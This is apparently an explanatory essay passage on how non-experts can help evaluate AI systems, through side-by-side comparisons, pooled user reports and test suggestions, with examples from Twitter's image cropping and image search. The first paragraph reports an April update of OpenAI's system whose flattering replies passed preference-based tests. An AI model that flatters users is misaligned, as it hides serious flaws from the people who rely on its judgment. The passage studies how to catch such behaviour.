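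**Side-by-side tests** give the same prompt to two versions of a system, so that users do not have to compare the new version with their memory of the old one. They are less of a safeguard than they seem, because if people prefer the more flattering of two replies, the comparison will only confirm that preference. OpenAI's usual tests before a release already include users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and its tests of the April update still looked positive. A better test would give both versions a business plan with a serious flaw and ask raters which one pointed it out. The raters would know the right answer in advance, like the teachers who could see at once when a sorting robot had guessed the wrong bin.

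Pooled reports can reveal patterns too small or too rare for one person to detect. Sixty-three people who each tested ten random pairs of photos could have found the racial disparity in Twitter's cropping, provided they reported every result. Collecting only the most striking pictures would have exaggerated the bias. ChatGPT's feedback buttons collected reports from many people but did not let them see or discuss each other's findings, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu. About 80% of the users they surveyed had not shared feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else.

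None of these methods would give a lay user good grounds to vouch for how a system will handle new situations. Non-experts can still help the people who have to make that judgment by suggesting what to test. DeVos and colleagues asked people to search for pictures of a wedding, expecting them to notice the mostly Western, Christian ceremonies and the lack of gay couples. Many participants also pointed out that there were no disabled people.
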